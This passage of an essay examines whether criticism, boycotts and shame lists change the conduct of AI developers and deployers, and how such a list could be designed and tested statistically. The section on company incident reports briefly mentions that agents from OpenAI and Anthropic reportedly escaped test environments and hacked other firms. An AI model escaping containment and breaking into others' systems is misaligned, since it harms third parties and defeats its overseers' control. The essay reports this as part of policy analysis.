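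The organisers' three main complaints were that Anthropic was presenting self-improvement to investors as an advantage, had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

The signatories disagree about much else. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Nate Soares, who runs an institute that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. Some had a commercial interest, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Tegmark also signed, as did David Krueger, one of the seven experts who had graded companies for the Safety Index in July. Their signatures don't contradict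 the Index, since Anthropic could be the best of nine companies and still not be safe.

Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, while more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close and later fell closer to $1 trillion. We can't attribute the drop to the statement. Anthropic had no earlier share prices to use in an event study, and AI shares had been selling off before the listing. Investors could also have learned little from the statement that wasn't already in Anthropic's prospectus, which warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

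An Anthropic spokesperson answered critics in general terms, telling Nolan that the company had tried to create a "race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. Two months earlier, the company had claimed to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

### The delay twelve days later

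On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its makers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. A critic could easily present the delay as a success, arguing that the statement shamed the company into slowing down.

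The dates do not show that the statement caused the delay. Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had "recently decided" on it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If the company decided before 18 November, the statement cannot have been the cause. An announcement after the listing would also look the same to outsiders whether or not the critics had changed anyone's mind.

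Anthropic was making safety announcements regularly that autumn, too. Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay in mid-September, the company reported on outside evaluators in mid-October, and the delay came at the end of November. The gaps average about 40 days. If the critics had published on a random day that autumn, the chance of an announcement within the next 12 days would have been roughly:

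12 ÷ 40 = 30%

So a coincidence of this sort is not surprising.

Anthropic also faced other pressures to delay. In early September its researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Public dissent from senior staff is probably harder for a company to ignore than a petition from professors. A new Congress was also about to take office, and the essay announcing the delay was mainly a proposal for legislation. The company may also simply have needed better security.

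One commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that OpenAI also had to slow down that autumn, by about as much as Anthropic, because of safety problems. If that is right, it is some evidence against the statement having caused Anthropic's delay, since the statement did not condemn OpenAI by name. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay would be partly cosmetic.

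In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The statement had demanded that people reject the company's ambitions, but named nothing Anthropic could do to satisfy its critics. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted AI research paused as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

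Amodei also thinks that praise can put pressure on AI companies. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, but it fits the OpenAI case, where the company's standing with researchers mattered. If he is right, Anthropic should worry more about safety researchers who stop applying for jobs there than about Nobel laureates. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

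### The ChatGPT boycott

At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, hours after the government had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing similar terms. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT. According to Euronews (2026), the campaign objected that the Pentagon could use the technology for "any lawful purpose".

News reports confirm a sharp reaction but not a large loss of users. Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app 295 percent more often on 28 February than the day before, compared with a usual daily change of about 9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026). Sensor Tower, the analytics firm behind that figure, also found that downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 37 percent on 27 February and 51 percent the next day, while ChatGPT's fell by 13 percent, as Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports.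 By 2 March, Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026). Some people who switched may have wanted to reward Anthropic for its refusal as much as to punish OpenAI.

QuitGPT's own numbers are hard to use. In March it claimed 2.5 million supporters, but Fox 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that these included people who had only pledged to leave or shared a post. Even if all of them had left, they would have been:

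2.5 million ÷ 900 million weekly users ≈ 0.3%

By June the QuitGPT campaign was citing 700,000 pledges to cancel, and one of its grievances was a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political group, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users that month, although AdNews' *Is ChatGPT headed the way of MSN?* (2026) also mentions a drop in paid subscriptions. Uninstalls in May were still 413 percent higher than a year earlier, according to a Feedbagel news summary, *"QuitGPT" Boycott Movement Gains Momentum*. The boycott may not be the cause of these losses, since the biggest AI providers keep fewer than half of their subscribers for a year, according to Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*.

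The boycott may have had more influence on the contract. Within days Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic, and said OpenAI would add wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Employees had also objected publicly, so the boycott was not the only pressure on the company. OpenAI kept the contract. Many boycotters switched to Anthropic, which had military customers of its own. The Safety Index's reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. When asked about the company's possible role in such a strike, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system.

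### What the companies gave and what they kept

| Criticism | What developers gave | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Index | Survey answers, perhaps fuller frameworks | Freedom to drop pledges to pause |
| Transparency Index | New disclosures in 2024 | Most details of training data and computing power |
| Reports on OpenAI's exit agreements | Release of most former staff | Ordinary confidentiality rules |
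| Complaints about Gemini 2.5 | A model card, three weeks late | The model on the market throughout |
| Statement against Anthropic | Nothing that can be traced to it | The plan to keep building stronger models |
| ChatGPT boycott | New contract wording | The contract |

The left-hand concessions require little sacrifice from companies, and outsiders can check most of them in an afternoon. A pause would set a company back much more, since Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and by that account six weeks is a large part of a company's lead. A pause is also hard to verify, because nobody without access to a company's computers can tell it from a gap in the schedule.

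Access for outside evaluators may therefore be the most useful measure on offer. Anthropic has begun to let them work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed to this in September, within days of Coxon's resignation, so, as with the delay, it is hard to say what prompted it. But these evaluators could at least tell the public whether the next delay is real.

The new safety frameworks matter less than their number suggests. The Safety Index's reviewers found that some lacked measurable limits, independent audits or a named person with the authority to stop a release. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. All three made this conditional on well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. Criticizing a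 single company cannot bring that about. As of July 2026 no developer had committed to stopping first, and Anthropic's six-week delay is the closest any of them has come since.

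## How should a shame list for AI deployers be built and tested?

A shame list for AI deployers should publish single incidents that outsiders can check rather than rank companies, and its publisher should decide how to test it before naming anyone. The AI Darwin Awards feature stories that are already famous, and the AI Safety Index grades a few developers, mostly on their documents. A list meant to change how ordinary deployers behave would need a different design, and each design choice has drawbacks.

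### What the publisher has to decide

The publisher needs to write a short standard before it names any companies. For customer chatbots, one rule might be that a company must honour what its chatbot promises or correct the promise within seven days of a complaint. Managers then know how to stay off the list, as they did with the tax and spam lists. However, some companies will do only what the rule requires, and a rule written this year won't cover new harms that appear next year.

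Each entry should rest on facts a stranger could confirm, such as a court ruling, a saved conversation or a test that anyone can repeat. Chatbots make repetition harder, because the same question can get a different answer each time. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer in one conversation out of ten, then:

chance of missing the fault in n attempts = 0.9ⁿ

If a system fails in one of every ten attempts on average, ten attempts would miss the failure 35 percent of the time, and 40 attempts only 1.5 percent of the time. Requiring checkable facts will skew the list towards public chatbots and away from systems that outsiders cannot test, such as software that scores loan applications.

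The entry should name the deployer first, because it chose to put the system in front of people and can order the supplier to repair it, as McDonald's could with Paradox. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in February 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whose grandmother had died. The airline had refused a refund that its website chatbot had described, and it denied liability for what the chatbot said. The entry should also name the supplier when the deployer could not have seen or changed the fault, or when the same fault turns up at a second customer. Naming the supplier takes more research, and some deployers will use it as an excuse, but an entry that warns the supplier's other customers may do more good than one that embarrasses a single deployer.

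Before publishing an entry, the list's editors should know who will read it and what those readers can do about it. For a shop's chatbot, the readers are the shop's customers and other companies considering the same product. For software that schedules shifts, the reader is probably a union. Sending entries directly to these people is slower than issuing a press release, and sometimes nobody who could put pressure on the company will care. Clearview's customers wanted what its critics condemned, so an entry about such a company should go to a regulator. However, companies will tell the publisher less if they expect it to pass their answers on to regulators.

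Companies should get the draft entry two weeks before publication, except where people are in immediate danger. The delay catches mistakes, lowers the risk of a lawsuit, and gives the company a chance to change before it is named. Most of the Slovenian debtors who responded paid at that stage. A company that repairs the fault and compensates people within the two weeks could stay off the list, but only once for the same fault. Otherwise it could repeat the fault and wait for the next draft entry before fixing it. The drawback of advance notice is that the company's lawyers can also use the time to prepare a threat or a flattering announcement.

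Every listed company needs a way off the list, as factories had under Indonesia's ratings. This requires retesting each company, so the cost grows with the list. Corrections should stay visible, with dates. Hostile companies can quote them, but a publisher that edits silently will lose credibility once someone compares the list with a saved copy.

### How one entry would read

The companies and the incident below are fictional.

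| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Deployer | Oakmere Furniture, which put the chatbot on its website and refused the refunds |
| Supplier | Chatterline Systems, because two other shops that use its chatbot had the same fault |
| What happened | From 3 March to 20 April 2026 the chatbot told customers they could return sale items within 60 days. The shop allows 14. Oakmere refused 23 refunds. |
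| Rule broken | A company honours what its chatbot promises, or corrects the promise within seven days of a complaint |
| Evidence | 23 saved conversations. On 18 April our testers got the wrong answer in 31 of 40 attempts. |
| Judgement | Oakmere made its customers pay for its chatbot's mistake |
| Reply | Oakmere blames a Chatterline update and has refunded nine customers. Chatterline did not answer. |
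| Way off the list | Refund the other 14 customers, and give the right answer in at least 38 of 40 new attempts on each of two dates |
| Referral | Sent to the consumer protection authority on 20 May |
| Corrections | 24 May: the first version said 25 refunds. Two of those customers had bought at full price. |

The judgement is the only part of an entry that shames anyone, and readers can disagree with it and still trust the rest. The publisher might also name the executive responsible, which would hurt more but raise the legal risk. If a corner shop has the same fault, the publisher should probably write to it privately and publicly list the supplier instead.

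### What the incident databases contain

A publisher looking for cases would start with public databases built mainly from news reports. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, where volunteers submit articles and editors review them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

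To enter either database, an incident has to pass six filters. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and judge it relevant. If seven in ten incidents passed each filter:

share of incidents that reach the database = 0.7⁶ ≈ 12%

The seven in ten figure is only an illustration, but the losses do multiply, and they are uneven. A chatbot that shocks an American user is easily recorded, while a credit model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never be. What gets recorded also depends heavily on what a few people happen to read, since 123 named contributors had sent the AI Incident Database 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

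Counting entries can mislead even when the entries are accurate. The OECD's software groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so a story that resurfaces a month later can become a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and estimated that the 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were about individuals, three reported safety tests, and three described broader patterns, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about its users. A ranking by number of entries would give the entry based on that statement the same weight as an entry about one person's suicide.

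The databases also do not record how much people use each system. Suppose one shop's chatbot causes 40 complaints in 10 million conversations and another's causes 10 in 100,000:

first shop: 40 ÷ 10 million = 4 per million

second shop: 10 ÷ 100,000 = 100 per million

The first shop would top a list based on counts, although the second shop's chatbot is 25 times as likely to cause a complaint. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked OpenAI to more of them than to any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and constant press attention, so its high count is weak evidence that it is more careless than a smaller company. Reporting bias may also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that reporters will ignore more incidents as AI becomes routine, so a deployer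 could appear to improve only because fewer of its incidents were reported.

The databases are therefore a good source of leads but a poor basis for a ranking. An editor can take an incident from them, confirm it, and identify the deployer and supplier, which many of the datasets leave out. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), for example, covers 1,331 incidents involving children but does not classify them by who built or deployed the systems.

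### What companies must report to governments

New laws require some companies to report incidents, but those laws will supply few names for a shame list. *Article 73* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for widespread infringements and some other grave cases.

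This duty applies to few systems so far. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page does not list a shop's customer-service chatbot among its examples of high-risk uses. Even when authorities receive reports, they have no general duty to publish them, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

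The postponing regulation does offer one useful source. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems in the largest online platforms. When it finds that one of these companies broke the rules, or accepts binding promises from one, it must publish the decision with the company's name and any penalty. A list could easily use those facts, and a company would struggle to dispute them.

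Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about which incidents count. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems". The article adds that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. That same month, Hennis (2026) argued in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI had reported something the EU AI Act may not have required it to report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face is reportable, but warns that future ones may not be.

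California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also send reports, but the law exempts all of these reports from public-records requests, according to the text on CounselStack. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary with anonymised, combined figures.

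On 18 November, California's government recommended expanding incident reporting and requiring independent oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These proposals may give officials a fuller picture, but they do not call for publishing names. Few companies report incidents voluntarily. CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of the 13 AI companies a Stanford group had studied did so regularly.

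### Why a list should not use companies' own reports

It is tempting to demand that governments publish every report with the company's name. The trouble is that a company decides whether to report, or at least how hard to look. Let L be what being named costs the company, p the chance that somebody else would expose the incident anyway, and F the extra penalty for having hidden it:

cost of reporting = L

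average cost of silence = p × (L + F)

A company loses less by reporting an incident than by hiding it only if F, the penalty for hiding it, is greater than L × (1 − p) ÷ p, where L is the loss from being named and p is the chance that outsiders would discover the incident. If they would discover one incident in ten, the penalty has to be more than nine times the loss from being named. Removing the name from the report reduces L, so the company loses little by reporting even when the penalty is small. Managers do not really calculate like this, and some report because they think it right, but being named still gives them a reason to hide incidents.

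*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries. Few systems combine learning from incidents with punishing companies for them, because people who fear a fine do not volunteer information.

AI may soon provide an example. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) covered a report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments, and Reuters reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open this month. An investigation seems justified, since the agents broke into other people's systems. But managers elsewhere who discover a smaller escape next year may be less willing to disclose it after seeing what happened to two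 companies that did.

American aviation deals with this by having one agency collect reports and another enforce the rules. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have sent accounts of near misses to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names and publishes the accounts. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, does not use them for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who broke a rule by mistake and reported it within ten days can usually avoid the penalty, even if the regulator learns of the violation another way. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes in the industry, for groups from flight attendants to airport staff. Crashes, by contrast, lead to public investigations that identify the airline.

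A shame list should name companies for harm that outsiders have established, and never use a report a company filed in confidence. If a company told its customers about a fault before anyone else found it, the entry should begin with that fact. The drawback is that the public will not learn which companies had near misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) warns that outsiders cannot hold developers to account for incidents recorded only in internal files. Separate reporting channels reduce this problem. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports. A shame list could draw on the public reports without exposing companies that reported in confidence.

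### A fall that needs no list

Suppose the publisher ignores the advice against ranking and lists the ten worst of 50 deployers. Suppose also that the deployers are equally careful, and that each has four incidents a year on average. Independent events like these follow a Poisson distribution:

chance of exactly k incidents in a year = 4ᵏ × e⁻⁴ ÷ k!

This gives a 10 percent chance of six incidents, 6 percent of seven, 3 percent of eight and 2 percent of nine or more. Among 50 deployers, the worst ten in a typical year might have 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 6 and 6 incidents, an average of seven. They were only unlucky, so the next year they average four again:

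(7 − 4) ÷ 7 ≈ 43%

The publisher could announce that the list had cut incidents by 43 percent when nobody had read it.

Real deployers differ in how careful they are, which shrinks the illusion but doesn't remove it. If their true averages varied around four incidents a year with a standard deviation of two, the worst ten would have about 8.4 incidents in the first year and 6.2 in the second. That 26 percent fall would happen even if the list had no effect, and it is well above the 16 percent that researchers credited to the spam rankings.

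### How many deployers a test needs

The remedy is a comparison group, and it has to be large. Suppose naming really does cut incidents by 16 percent, from 4 to 3.36 a year. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and no more than a 5 percent chance of reporting one that does not exist. The numbers 0.84 and 1.96 below come from those two requirements:

deployers in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (4 + 3.36) ÷ (4 − 3.36)² ≈ 140

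So the test needs about 140 listed and 140 unlisted deployers. With only 25 in each group, it would reliably detect only a fall of about 36 percent or more. If some deployers are also more careful than others, as in the second example above, the test needs roughly 270 in each group, although adjusting for each deployer's earlier record would undo part of that increase.

Two years of follow-up would halve the 140, because each deployer would have twice as many incidents to count. Replacing incident reports with a better outcome measure would help more. Incident reports are also biased, because journalists look harder at listed companies and so find more incidents there. The publisher could instead put the same 200 questions to every deployer's chatbot, using testers who do not know which companies are listed. If the average chatbot got 20 answers wrong, the same formula would require only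 about 28 deployers in each group, or somewhat more because chatbots differ. The testers should change the questions for each round of testing, or suppliers will fix only the answers they expect to be tested on.

### Three ways to choose the comparison group

| Design | Whom the publisher names | Deployers needed for a 16% fall | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random listing | Half of the deployers that broke the standard, by lot | About 140 in each group | Leaves known faults unpublished |
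| Cut-off rule | Every deployer above a set score | About 385 in each group | Companies can aim just below the line |
| Staggered publication | Every deployer that broke the standard, in random order | About 140 named while 140 wait | Those waiting may improve early |

The numbers assume four incidents a year and a one-year comparison.

Choosing at random which deployers to list gives the clearest test of whether listing works, because the listed and unlisted groups then differ only by chance. If every deployer also gets the same private letter, any further difference between the groups comes from publicity. But a publisher that knows a chatbot is giving dangerous medical advice can't keep quiet for the sake of an experiment, so this design suits only minor faults. Unlisted deployers also read the list, and if they improve for fear of being named, the comparison will understate the list's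 effect. Randomizing whole cities or industries would reduce that problem but would require many of them.

A cut-off is easier to defend than a lottery, since the publisher applies the same rule to everyone. Researchers can then compare deployers just above and just below the line, as Johnson did with American workplace fines. This takes more companies than a lottery, because those above the line are also worse on average and the analysis has to separate that difference from the effect of being listed. In the textbook case it takes 2.75 times as many, which is where the 385 comes from. The design also conflicts with the published standard, because a deployer that knows the line can stop just short of it. OSHA's threshold worked as an experiment partly because employers did not know about it. The publisher could avoid this problem by scoring conduct from before it announced the rule, but only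 for the first list. A raw incident count makes a poor score in any case, since no company can score between four incidents and five.

Staggered publication is probably the best compromise. The publisher names every deployer that broke the standard, but in batches over a year or two, in random order. Deployers not yet named serve as the comparison group. The publisher can name urgent cases early if the researchers leave them out of the analysis. Deployers that expect to be named may improve beforehand, which would hide part of the effect. The publisher can measure that part separately by announcing the list in some industries several months before others. Whichever design it chooses, the publisher should write down the outcome and the analysis before publishing the first name, so that nobody can later pick the most favorable comparison.

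### Why this cannot test frontier developers

These designs need dozens or hundreds of companies, but only a handful build the most powerful models. In January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers under SB 53 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as a large one, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A looser definition gives the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. If a publisher named four of them, and each of the nine averaged four incidents a year, naming would have to cut incidents by about three quarters for the formula to reliably detect the effect.

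The unnamed developers would not be a fair comparison either. They hire from the same small group of researchers, deal with the same journalists and regulators, and would quickly learn that the other four had been named. Their incidents also depend on when they release new models, and the effect of release timing could easily outweigh the effect of being named. Collecting data for ten years would add incidents but no companies, and the models in the last year would have little in common with those in the first.

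For these companies, researchers have to rely on dates, internal documents and people who were present for the decision. For example, Metro's spokesman said the company had replaced its customer cards because of protests. A similar statement from inside an AI developer would be better evidence than any comparison of nine companies.
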